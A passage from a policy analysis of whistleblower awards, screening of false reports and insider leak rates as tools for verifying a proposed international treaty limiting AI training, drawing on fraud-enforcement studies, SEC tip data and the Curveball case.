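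The study written with AI in mind is the least informative on this point. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They usually spent between 90 minutes and three hours researching each case, mostly on interviews and news reports.

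At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least ten had a grudge, and eight (27%) had some financial motive. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range is due to incomplete records), and at least four received death threats.

Everyone in the sample reported, so we cannot tell from the figures whether conscience does more than money to make people report. Suppose 1,000 insiders learn of violations, and 870 of them think the violations are morally wrong. If 3% of those 870 and 3% of the other 130 report, there will be 30 whistleblowers, about 26 of them with a moral motive. That proportion matches the real sample, even though motive made no difference to who reported in this example. Testing the effect of motive would require data on people who knew about a violation and stayed silent. Beri and Baker collected information about the whistleblowers'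 colleagues, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

The financial figure is even harder to interpret, because only four of the 30 used a procedure that could have paid them. Few people will have a financial motive when nobody is offering money, whether or not rewards are effective. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and base their support for awards largely on other research.

### Frauds with and without an award

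A better test compares insiders who could earn an award with insiders who could not. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, made this comparison for large US companies. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They excluded smaller companies, dismissed cases and settlements below $3 million, among others, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles on each to work out who had exposed it.

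Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). The employees' share was 41% in healthcare and 14% in all other industries. The US government pays for much of the country's healthcare, so an employee who discovers fraud there can often earn an award through a qui tam suit, while one who discovers false accounts at a software company usually can't. Employees in the sample who won qui tam suits collected an average of $46.7 million.

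Dyck and colleagues tested two explanations, unrelated to awards, for the gap between healthcare and other industries. People in regulated industries may be more alert to wrongdoing, or healthcare companies may have fewer layers of management, so that more employees see what executives do. Neither explanation removed the gap. However, employees exposed only 27 frauds in the whole sample, and the percentages imply that fewer than a dozen of those were in healthcare. Classifying two or three cases differently would change the 41% considerably.

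Dyck and colleagues also found no effect from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave employees of listed companies legal protection when they reported fraud. This counts against protecting insiders without paying them, but the sample ends only two years after the act, and the law may not have changed what employers did. Of the 17 employees whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties significantly. Several told journalists that they would not report fraud again.

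### When courts raised the rewards

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) is the study closest to an experiment. Three appeals-court rulings made suits under the False Claims Act more lucrative for whistleblowers in some parts of the United States but not in others. Appeals courts assign each case to three judges at random, and whistleblowers could not choose when a ruling would come. Using more than 5,000 suits from 1994 to 2012, Dey and colleagues compared courts that had to follow each ruling with courts that did not, before and after the ruling.

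The affected courts received 6.9% more suits. The share ending in a settlement rose by about 3%, when it should have fallen if all the extra suits had been baseless. The Justice Department also joined a larger share of the suits and investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer. Whistleblowers were no less likely than before to have raised the problem inside the company first, although employers often fear that awards will tempt staff to go straight to the government.

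Better information may not explain all of this, because a ruling that increases damages also gives the Justice Department more to win from a long investigation and gives the company more reason to settle. The increase in suits is therefore stronger evidence than the increase in settlements. This evidence also concerns people who could already earn an award, so it does not show what happens when a government first offers money.

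Applying the result to AI is also difficult because a False Claims Act whistleblower has to find a lawyer and bring a case, whereas an AI whistleblower would probably just send a report to the verifying body. In a model by Casey and Niblett, the cost of suing discourages people with poor information, so cutting rewards and raising costs can often improve enforcement. If they are right, larger awards could attract a worse mix of reports to an agency than Dey and colleagues found in the courts.

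Dey and colleagues also compared up to 1,168 whistleblowers with similar colleagues at the same companies. The whistleblowers' long-term income was about $6,500 a year lower, or 8.6%. The expected reward of about $140,000 would cover that loss for more than 21 years. These findings are much more favourable than those of Dyck and colleagues, but they may understate the losses because the income figures are medians for the neighbourhoods where people lived. A whistleblower who lost a good job but stayed in her house would appear to have lost nothing. At the same rate of loss, an AI researcher who earned $1 million would lose $86,000 a year, and $140,000 would cover that for less than two years.

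### What a report is worth to investigators

Additional reports are useful only if they help investigators. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, studied cases that the SEC and the Justice Department brought over false company accounts after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. To identify those involving a whistleblower, they used sources including 934 complaints by employees who said their employers had punished them for reporting financial misconduct.

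Cases with a whistleblower ended in higher penalties and longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2015), covered 1,133 cases dating back to 1978, including 145 with a whistleblower. On average, a whistleblower's involvement was associated with about $77 million more in penalties for the company and almost 22 more months in prison for employees.

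Employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have brought heavy penalties anyway. Call and colleagues adjusted for factors such as how long the fraud lasted and how many senior executives were involved, but a regulator may know things about a case that no dataset records. They also say that they did not set out to evaluate any reward programme. Their results support the view that insiders are valuable, which few opponents of awards deny, but do not show whether money leads more insiders to come forward.

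### Whether awards deter fraud

Supporters hope that awards will prevent violations as well as expose them. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) examined this in Medicare, the US public health insurance for disabled people and those over 65. For four groups of successful False Claims Act suits, he estimated what Medicare would have spent on the disputed treatments if nobody had sued. He combined other kinds of spending into a mix that had followed the same path before the suits, then measured how far the disputed spending fell below that mix over the next five years.

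| What the whistleblowers alleged | Settlements | Medicare savings over five years, after Leder-Luis |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals inflated costs to claim extra payments for expensive patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
| The maker of Botox promoted it for unapproved uses | $600 million | –$42 million |
| Hospitals kept patients overnight for a minor spine procedure | $214 million | $281 million |
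| Hospitals admitted patients who did not need to stay | $172 million | $1.22 billion |

The savings add up to $18.9 billion, about ten times the settlements, but 92% of them come from the group involving inflated hospital costs. The other three groups together saved about $1.46 billion, compared with $990 million in settlements. Spending on Botox rose, perhaps because US regulators approved it for migraine two months after the settlement.

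The total also depends heavily on what Medicare would otherwise have spent. If spending had stayed flat without the suits, the savings would be $5.6 billion. Leder-Luis also let the comparison spending come from different years. Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) criticises this as one more thing the researcher can adjust, but accepts his conclusion because the gains are large and the costs small. Leder-Luis puts the government's costs for all healthcare suits filed in 2018 at no more than $108.5 million.

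His estimates measure what successful suits achieved, but not what would have happened without a reward law. Some of the whistleblowers might have reported without a reward, and officials might have found some of the frauds themselves. Private suits may also replace public ones. Nguyen and Perez (2018) report in *Privatizing Plaintiffs* that state agencies bring fewer civil fraud cases where private people have more to gain from suing.

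Lawsuits also do not always deter fraud. *Fighting Health Care Fraud* (Leder-Luis, 2026) examines fraud involving ambulance rides for dialysis patients who did not need them. Civil suits had no effect on Medicare's payments for these rides, while criminal cases reduced them by about 20%. A rule that a doctor must confirm the need before Medicare pays cut them by 68%. Civil suits can begin without a whistleblower, so this is not a direct test of awards. But a treaty requirement for approval before a large training run would resemble the doctor's rule, and might prevent more violations at declared companies than awards would.

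The SEC's award programme began for all listed companies at almost the same time, in 2011, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used state law to find one. Some states already paid people who exposed fraud against the state, which could include false accounts at a company whose shares the state's pension fund owned. Insiders at those companies could therefore earn an award before 2011, so the SEC's programme should have changed less for them.

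Berger and Lee estimate that the probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at newly covered companies, relative to companies that state laws already covered. They also find that state laws deterred more fraud where they offered whistleblowers more money, which suggests that payment mattered and not only legal protection. They cite another study's estimate that 11.2% of large US companies commit fraud. If that is right, a 17% reduction would mean that the awards kept roughly 2% of these companies from committing fraud.

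Berger and Lee could not observe fraud directly, so they used the F-score, a formula that estimates the chance of manipulation from a company's published accounts. A manager who feared whistleblowers might have made his accounts look more normal without becoming more honest. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Lee's earlier dissertation estimated that state laws reduced the probability of fraud by 7%, while the article put the reduction at 11.5%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) also reports a deterrent effect, based on accruals, the part of a company's profit that it has not yet received or paid in cash.

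### When money discourages reporting

An award could also reduce reporting by crowding out moral motives, though this is mainly a danger with small awards. In the insider's inequality, an offer adds qR, the chance of payment times the award, but may lower m, the value she places on doing the right thing. The offer backfires if m falls by more than qR. For an insider who is indifferent to risk, a 24% chance of a $10 million award is worth $2.4 million, so the offer would have to destroy a very strong moral motive to make her less likely to report. The same chance of a $100,000 award is worth only $24,000, and a slight distaste for being paid could outweigh it.

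Feldman and Lobel (2010) tested this in *The Incentives Matrix*, in survey experiments with more than 2,000 US employees. In some situations, employees offered money were less willing to report than those offered none. According to Beri and Baker, Wallmeier's 2023 review of the experimental research found that rewards generally make people more likely to report, but that the evidence on crowding out is conflicting.

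Experiments have an advantage over the fraud studies because researchers can decide at random who is offered an award. But survey participants don't lose their careers over their answers, and awards are meant to make up for that loss, so these experiments may understate how much awards help. The fraud data offer a rough check on whether crowding out is strong in practice. If it were, employees should expose fewer frauds in healthcare, where they can earn awards, than elsewhere, but Dyck and colleagues found the opposite. The court rulings are less useful here because the people they affected already knew that they might be paid.

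Interviews with people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act suggest that moral motives can survive the offer of money. The 26 people interviewed for *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2010) gave integrity, justice and altruism as their three main motives, although the law entitled them to a share of the proceeds. Half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia, and many thought the money did not match what they had sacrificed (Bankhead, 2010). But people who stand to gain from a lawsuit have an obvious reason to emphasise their integrity, and the interviews could not include anyone deterred by the offer of money.

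Awards may also affect when people report. In an experiment by Scheetz and Wall, office workers and managers who knew about the SEC's awards seemed more inclined to delay reporting. In follow-up interviews, people were unsure whether qualifying for an award depends on the size of the fraud or of the penalty. Someone who thinks the fraud must pass a threshold has a reason to let it grow. A verifying body for AI could avoid some of this delay by paying for reports of any unregistered cluster above the legal limit, however small.

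### The UK regulators' objection

In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority advised a parliamentary committee against copying the US award programmes. They saw no empirical evidence that payment increased the number or quality of reports. They also objected that awards would benefit only the few people whose information led to a penalty, would not protect the rest, and would be complex and expensive to administer.

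The claim about evidence was already debatable in 2014, because Dyck and colleagues had published their comparison of healthcare with other industries. It is harder to defend now that Dey and colleagues, and Berger and Lee, have published their studies. The point about the few who benefit still holds, since the SEC refuses far more claims than it pays. But that is a reason for governments to protect every whistleblower as well as paying some.

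Britain has since moved towards paying whistleblowers, at least for tax. An April 2025 article, listed on whistleblower.law's page *Mary Inman*, announced a US-style reward programme for reports of tax fraud and suggested that the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes the most complex fraud and bribery cases, might follow. Tax is the easiest place to start because the government can pay the whistleblower from the money a successful report brings in.

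### From fraud to AI

The evidence applies best to a company that breaks an AI law in a country with working courts, where an employee could report to an agency that works much as the SEC does. Judging by the fraud evidence, awards would probably bring in some true reports that the agency would not otherwise receive, but how many is much less clear. Employees exposed nearly three times as large a share of frauds in healthcare as in other industries, whereas the court rulings increased the number of suits by only 6.9%. Both findings could be right, because the first compares having an award with mostly not having one, and the second compares a large award with a larger one.

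A False Claims Act suit can recover up to three times what the government lost to fraud. But a forbidden training run, even one by a company, may not have earned anything by the time inspectors find it, so the whistleblower's award would depend entirely on the fine lawmakers had set.

Speed is a more serious problem. Wrongdoing typically lasted about three years in the 19 of Beri and Baker's cases where it was continuing and had a known end. At least two-thirds of whistleblowers in the full sample first reported within a year of discovering the problem, but half of all first reports went to someone inside the organisation, and many people had to report more than once before anything changed. The hidden warehouse with 480 chips in the earlier example could pass the MIRI draft's ban threshold in 24 days. A programme that worked only as fast as Beri and Baker's cases would often expose a training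 run after it had finished. It could still catch the cluster during installation, or stop the company from using the finished model.

The fraud studies offer almost no guidance on secret state projects. Governments were responsible for the wrongdoing in 43% of Beri and Baker's cases, so people do report on their own governments, but the studies that measured the effect of money all concern companies and other private organisations under US law. Whistleblowers in those studies could sue an employer that retaliated and expect a court to enforce an award. An insider in a state project would be reporting on the government that runs the courts and would have to pay any fine. If she put her chance of payment at 0.1%, a $100 million award would be worth only $100,000 to her, less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

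## Can false reports be sorted from true ones?

Rewards that persuade more insiders to report may also attract false reports, which a verifying body would have to tell from true ones. Ignoring a true report would let a forbidden training run continue, while acting on a false one would waste an inspection and send foreign officials into a lawful laboratory.

People send false reports for different reasons, so a remedy that stops one kind may do nothing about another. A technician may report a locked room full of chips in good faith, not knowing that her employer has registered them. A colleague who wants her supervisor's job may accuse him out of malice. Someone may invent a hidden cluster in the hope of an award. And a government that is secretly breaking the treaty may send thousands of false reports so that inspectors overlook the true one.

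Rotblat warned that a stream of false alarms could overwhelm the system and even cause international crises, and that a violator might want this to happen in order to discredit citizen reporting. He compared the problem to hoax calls about bombs on aircraft. The authorities were learning to cope with those calls, and he thought they could learn to screen treaty reports too, though he said the question needed more study.

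### Tips and awards at the SEC

The SEC has sorted whistleblowers' tips since 2011. In fiscal 2024 it received about 24,980 tips, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen, and granted awards to 47 people. The latest figures, from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026), are about 26,000 tips and awards to 65 people.

| Fiscal year | Tips | People awarded | Tips per person awarded |
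|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 24,980 | 47 | about 530 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 48 | about 560 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | 65 | about 400 |

These ratios make the tips look worse than they are. According to the SEC, two people sent about 12,000 of the tips in fiscal 2025, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Excluding their tips, there were about 310 tips per person awarded in 2025 and fewer than 235 in 2024. The SEC does not explain their motives. But if two people can produce more than half of a national regulator's tips in a year, a hostile government could too. The SEC knew who sent these tips and could presumably set them aside quickly, whereas an organised campaign would use thousands of invented names.

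A true tip can also go unrewarded if the fraud is too small to qualify, investigators never use the information, or the tip arrives too late to add anything. Of the 47 people who received awards in fiscal 2024, 27 had prompted the SEC to open an investigation or examination and 20 had contributed significantly to one already open, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

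Many whistleblowers never apply for an award. They have 90 days to do so after the SEC announces a large enough case, and in fiscal 2024 the SEC received only 396 applications, about one for every 63 tips. Awards also come years after the tips that earned them, so the two columns in the table mostly describe different people.

The agency's capacity and attitude also affect how many tips lead to enforcement actions or awards. If one in 20 of the 15,000 tips that other people sent in fiscal 2025 was true, the SEC would have received 750 true tips, but it brought only 456 enforcement actions that year. According to Whistleblower Network News, the agency refused every award claim it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Yet by the end of that year it had paid more people than in either of the previous two years. Whistleblowers are unlikely to have become so much more truthful in nine months.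 Smoak (2026) suggests in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that the agency has become stingier with awards in general, though Smoak writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

An agency that rejected reports from everyone with a motive to harm the accused would lose some true ones. About 38% of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in fiscal 2024 were outsiders, a group that can include investors and competitors, and a competitor has an obvious reason to damage the company it reports. An agency therefore has to check the facts of a report whatever it thinks of the person who made it.

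AI may make those checks more important. Lawyers for whistleblowers say it is causing a surge of tips, some of which may lead to "compelling" cases (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*). The SEC's total fell slightly in fiscal 2026, though a drop in tips from the two prolific tipsters could be hiding a surge from others. A chatbot can help an accountant describe a real fraud clearly, but it can also help a liar invent one in convincing detail, so a well-written report is weaker evidence than it used to be.

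A new office for AI would need enough people to check the reports it receives. Beri and Baker recommend staffing and funding it properly for "tip-sifting", but their study is about how to attract reports. All 30 whistleblowers they studied eventually succeeded, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how common false reports are.

### Two checks and twenty inspections

A single check is seldom enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a verifying body receives 1,000 reports about one country in a year, and only five are true. Its staff interview each person who made a report and look for contradictions. If this screen passes 90% of the true reports and only 5% of the false ones, about 50 false reports will pass along with four or five true ones.

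On average, the screen passes 4.5 true reports and about 50 of the 995 false ones, so only 8% of the reports that pass are true. A report that passes is about 17 times more likely to be true than a report picked at random before screening, but false reports still outnumber true ones by 11 to one because they were so common to begin with.

The staff could then put the 54 reports through a second check of the same quality, perhaps by comparing them with chip registers and satellite images. About four true reports and 2.5 false ones would pass, so 62% of the remaining reports would be true.

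| Stage | True reports left | False reports left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| After one check | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% |
| After two independent checks | 4.1 | 2.5 | 62% |

After one check, the body would have 54 candidate sites, but MIRI's draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If it chose among the sites at random, it would expose one or two of the five violations. After two checks, it could inspect every remaining site, expose about four violations and still have 13 inspections left. However, about half the time, the second check would discard one more true report.

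The result depends on the second check being independent, meaning that a false report that has passed the first check is no more likely than any other false report to pass the second. Suppose a guard reports a hidden cluster that does not exist, and has also told a technician about it. An analyst who asks the technician to confirm the report will hear the same story again. If every second source had heard the story from the first, the second check would remove almost none of the roughly 50 false reports, but the body's staff would believe that most of their remaining reports were true.

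Even partial dependence between sources would make the second check much less effective. If half of the false reports that passed the first check came with a second source that wasn't independent, about 26 false reports would pass both checks instead of 2.5. Only 13% of the remaining reports would be true, and there would again be too many to inspect. So before treating two sources as independent, the staff should ask each person how they know what they reported. Chip serial numbers provide another independent check, because the body can compare them with records that neither person has seen.

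A flood of false reports can defeat even independent checks. If the violator added 10,000 false reports of ordinary quality, about 25 of them would pass both checks. The body would then have roughly 32 candidates, only four of them true, and would have to leave a third of the sites uninspected.

### The dispute over three or seven inspections

Twenty inspections a year may be more than governments would accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

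*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article that applies the history of arms control to AI, says that each government based its figure on a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could tolerate, not on a calculation of how many suspicious tremors there would be. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and the negotiations for a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that would have required such visits.

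In the example with two checks, three inspections would expose about two of the five violations on average, while seven would cover every remaining site. A difference that seemed small in 1963 could thus decide whether a screening system finds most violations or misses most. *If Anyone Builds It* would let a majority of the treaty's Executive Council change the limit of 20. But the council could also lower the limit, and might want to after several embarrassing visits to innocent sites.

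Governments resist inspections partly because inspectors can learn things unrelated to the treaty. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes as well as permitted research. An inspector checking whether a training run was legal might also learn how quickly the state could mobilise its chips in a crisis. This gives rival governments a motive for false reports besides awards or grudges, since a state that wanted to see inside a particular data centre could arrange for someone to report it.

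Daley proposes designing monitoring to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a site complies, and letting the inspected side check what the monitors have collected. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. If it did work, a false report would harm the accused less and give the accuser less to gain, and governments might agree to more inspections.

### Curveball

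The best-documented failure to sort a false report from a true one is the case of "Curveball", the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence officers that he had worked on biological weapons factories that Iraq had hidden in trailers. The Germans passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency circulated almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the 2005 findings of the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

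In October 2002 US intelligence agencies told the government with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. The commission found that the claim about mobile factories rested almost entirely on Curveball. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, described the factories to the UN Security Council and cited an eyewitness to an accident that had supposedly killed 12 technicians. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq six weeks later but found no such factories.

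Several checks could have exposed Curveball. The Germans did not let American intelligence officers question him before the war, so the people who relied on his story could not test it. The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated his claims without checking whether he was reliable. The only American official who met him in those years had doubts about him afterward. In the autumn of 2002, a German official warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be making things up. CIA officers later said they had passed the warning on, but the agency's leaders said they never received it.

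Satellite images also contradicted Curveball, showing a wall where he said the trailers drove in and out of a building. Analysts attributed the wall to Iraqi deception. After that, almost no image could have counted against him, because even a blocked view of the trailers seemed to confirm that Iraq was hiding them.

Powell also mentioned other sources, which made the story sound independently confirmed. One was an Iraqi defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator in May 2002. But nobody had withdrawn his original report, so officials kept using it. Curveball's almost 100 reports also made the evidence seem extensive, though they all came from one man.

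In March 2004 the CIA was finally able to question him, and he could not explain the contradictions in his account. Two months later the agency declared him a fabricator. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein. He had also wanted asylum. A rule against paying for unconfirmed reports would not have affected either motive.

The invasion might have happened without Curveball. The US Senate's intelligence committee published an exchange from the day before Powell's speech, in which the American who had met Curveball raised his doubts with a CIA official. The official replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had said. Screening works only if the people who receive the result are willing to change their minds. A treaty council whose members had already decided that a rival was cheating might likewise ignore doubts about a weak report.

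### Punishing the innocent

If a verifying body acts on false reports, it harms more than the people it wrongly accuses, because deterrence depends on the gap between the guilty's and the innocent's chances of punishment. A company that cares only about money will comply if

(g − i) × F > B

where g is the chance of punishment if it violates the agreement, i is the chance of punishment if it does not, F is the fine and B is its expected profit from the violation.

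Suppose the fine is $50 million and a violator has a 60% chance of paying it. If innocent companies are never fined, breaking the law adds $30 million to a company's expected fines, so a company that expects to gain $25 million from a violation will comply. If false reports lead to fines for 20% of innocent companies, a company that complies still expects to pay $10 million, and breaking the law adds only $20 million. The same company will now break the law, even though a violator's chance of being fined is still 60%.

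Iraq is an extreme example of this problem. After the war, US investigators concluded that it had abandoned its biological weapons programme in the 1990s. Iraq had hidden much from inspectors in earlier years, so other states had reason to doubt its denials. Still, governments elsewhere could have concluded that giving up forbidden weapons would not protect them from punishment. The body verifying an AI agreement could limit this damage by treating reports only as reasons to inspect and punishing only violations that inspectors find.

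### Paying for confirmed reports and punishing lies

If the body pays only after inspectors have confirmed a violation, someone who reports a made-up cluster will normally earn nothing. Szilard's refundable award lacks this safeguard. Confirmation works best for physical violations, such as hidden servers.

The rule has less effect on other kinds of false report. It does not stop a malicious colleague or a hostile government, since neither wants the money. It also does not cover asylum, which Article X offers whether or not a report is confirmed. An honest engineer in danger needs that protection, but it also allows someone like Curveball to get asylum with a false report.

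Penalties for lying could deter some of these people, but only if courts can tell liars from honest whistleblowers. In a simplified example, a liar's expected gain is the award R times the chance f that the authorities believe her, and her expected loss is the penalty P times the chance d that a court convicts her of lying.

With a $10 million award and an f of 2%, a lie is worth $200,000. If d is 30%, a penalty that would cost the liar $1 million is enough to deter her, because her expected loss is $300,000. The penalty hardly affects the honest insider from earlier sections, who would lose $2.5 million by reporting. She still reports, because her 30% chance of the award is worth $3 million, and the risk that a court wrongly convicts her of lying, perhaps 1%, costs her $10,000 on average.

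Suppose the courts are much less accurate. A liar has a 15% chance of being believed, so the lie is worth $1.5 million on average, and the penalty has to exceed $5 million to deter her. If the honest insider also faces a 15% risk of wrongful conviction, that penalty costs her $750,000 on average. Her expected gain falls to $2.25 million, less than she would lose by reporting, so she stays silent. The government could persuade her to report by raising the award to $12 million and the penalty to just over $6 million. Spagnolo and colleagues likewise find that larger awards and tougher penalties should be combined.

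If the courts cannot tell a liar from an honest insider at all, both have the same chance of being paid and the same chance of being punished. Any penalty large enough to deter the liar then also wipes out the honest insider's gain, however large the award. An authority should therefore not offer a large award for claims it cannot check.

Rotblat proposed penalties only for deliberate falsehoods, which would spare the technician who did not know about the register. But it is difficult to prove that someone lied, and a hostile government will not punish agents whom it told to lie. The SEC has a milder sanction that needs less proof. It can permanently bar a person who has filed three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. This saves staff time by stopping persistent claimants who use their own names, but it would not stop large numbers of claims filed under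 invented names.

### Acting on a report without exposing its author

Some true reports will never come with proof, and acting on them can endanger the people who sent them. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an employer who can threaten to punish anyone likely to have reported him. If inspectors come only after a report, he can infer from their arrival that somebody talked. This lets him make the threat credible, so his staff stay silent, and an authority that responds to every report may end up receiving none.

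Their solution is that the authority should sometimes inspect sites that nobody has reported and sometimes leave reported sites alone, so that an inspection is weaker evidence of a report. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that one of his employees has reported him. If the authority inspects 20% of reported sites and 5% of the others, an inspection raises his estimate only to 31%, which may not be enough for him to dismiss a valuable engineer.

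Chassang and Padró i Miquel would start with such low rates to get people reporting, then raise both in the same proportion. At 40% and 10%, the operator's estimate is still 31%, but he is twice as likely to face an inspection. If reports then become rarer, the authority has some reason to think violations have too, because it has not made reporting any more dangerous. They show that an authority can use unverifiable reports alone to estimate bounds on the amount of wrongdoing, even if some of the people reporting have reasons to lie.

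The method requires extra inspections, though. In a country with 100 sites, ten of them reported, the higher rates would require 13 inspections a year, nine of them at unreported sites. That fits within a limit of 20 but not Khrushchev's limit of three. *If Anyone Builds It* allows challenge inspections only on credible information, so visits to unreported sites would need a separate legal basis. The body can choose at random only among sites it knows about, so the method would protect an engineer at a declared data centre much better than one in a secret laboratory, where any visit suggests that somebody revealed the address.

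### Anonymous reports

Rotblat wanted the authority that receives reports to disregard anonymous ones, and to look into each person's good faith before doing anything else. Most current proposals would allow anonymous reports. MIRI's draft requires channels that people can use anonymously, and Beri and Baker recommend letting AI whistleblowers report through a lawyer or an anonymous website. Only 13% of the whistleblowers in their sample sought anonymity, but they think the share is low because well-known cases tend to involve named whistleblowers.

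Rotblat's rule of discarding anonymous reports makes more sense when the body is short of inspections. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 reports, 80% of the false reports and three of the five true ones are anonymous. If the body discards the anonymous reports and puts the rest through two independent checks, about 76% of the reports that pass will be true, up from 62%. But it will expose fewer than two violations instead of about four. It will also need only two inspections instead of six or seven, but that reduction matters little when the treaty allows 20.

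The rule becomes more attractive during a flood of reports. If most of 10,000 extra reports were anonymous, ignoring them would free the inspectors to follow up the rest. A less drastic option would be to require more detail in anonymous reports as their number grew, such as a chip serial number that the staff can look up. A violating government could get around that by using the serial numbers of its own chips to send inspectors to an empty warehouse. But it would need a plausible building for each false report, and satellites might show that the building had never drawn much power.

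A whistleblower can be anonymous to her employer without being anonymous to the verifying body. In the private visits that Baker and colleagues propose, the inspector knows who the employee is and can ask how she learned what she is reporting, while her employer does not learn what she said. Knowing a source's name is not enough if the verifying body cannot question him. The Germans knew who Curveball was, but the agencies that relied on him had no chance to question him.

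## Would a secret state project be exposed from inside?

Whistleblower programmes depend on insiders coming forward, and sceptics doubt that anyone in a secret state project would. A government can recruit people it has already vetted for weapons or intelligence work, house them together, read their messages and threaten their families. It can also favour recruits who believe that a rival is running the same kind of project. Baker and colleagues, who support whistleblower programmes, concede that a state could defeat them by using a small group of vetted and closely watched staff.

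Intelligence agencies also have long practice at keeping secrets. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s. Prouty described how planners divided up secret operations so that no single leak could reveal much. He also thought professional secret-keepers were far more reliable than talkative politicians.

### How many people would know

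Supporters of insider reporting reply that advanced AI takes too many people to keep secret. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers that introduced three models from 2023 and 2024: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Among later models, OpenAI listed 417 people for GPT-4o and 260 for o1, while Google's paper on Gemini 2.5 had 3,295 authors, according to *Google hides secret message in name list of 3,295 AI researchers*.

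The contributor lists differ so much partly because companies credit people differently. A state could manage with fewer people than most of the lists name, since it would have no product to sell and could copy published methods. OpenAI described only 85 of GPT-4's contributors as core.

But OpenAI's list omits the Microsoft staff who designed and managed the computing infrastructure for GPT-4, and none of the three lists is likely to include the people who built, maintained or supplied the data centres. Many of these people would know only that a site exists, but that could be enough for a report, since an unregistered cluster would itself violate an agreement like MIRI's.

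If the state also had to defeat monitoring devices on its chips, it would need specialists in hardware security, who are rare. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200. A verifying body could contact most of them and explain how to report a secret project, though a state that expected this could train its own specialists.

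Spreading the chips over many small sites would hide them from satellites but involve more people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that MIRI's draft treaty had made this possible, because each site could stay below the limit of 16 H100s. MIRI has since added a limit on the chips' total memory, which would force a violator to use about five times as many sites. It now expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and thinks no one could guarantee that every technician would keep quiet. If each technician looked after 50 sites, 20,000 sites would need 400 technicians. But their employer could tell them that the machines served a telephone network, so some or all of them might not know they had anything to report.

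### The leak calculation

Let p be the chance that any one participant exposes the project in a given year, N the number of participants and t the number of years. If the participants act independently and p never changes, the chance that at least one of them exposes the project is

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

A project with 300 people, slightly more than OpenAI credited for GPT-4, would have an even chance of being exposed within two years if each participant had about a 1 in 870 chance (0.12%) of exposing it each year.

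Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to measure p from real scandals, to show that a faked Moon landing, for example, would have involved too many people to stay secret. His three cases were PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from black men with syphilis; and unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, then calculated p from the number of people involved. The result was about four in a million per year for both PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million per year for the FBI case.

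| People involved | Chance of exposure within two years at Grimes's lowest rate (4 in a million) | At his highest rate (245 in a million) | At 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04% | 2% | 11% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 14% | 51% |
| 1,254 (as for Gemini) | 1% | 46% | 95% |
| 3,295 (as for Gemini 2.5) | 3% | 80% | over 99% |

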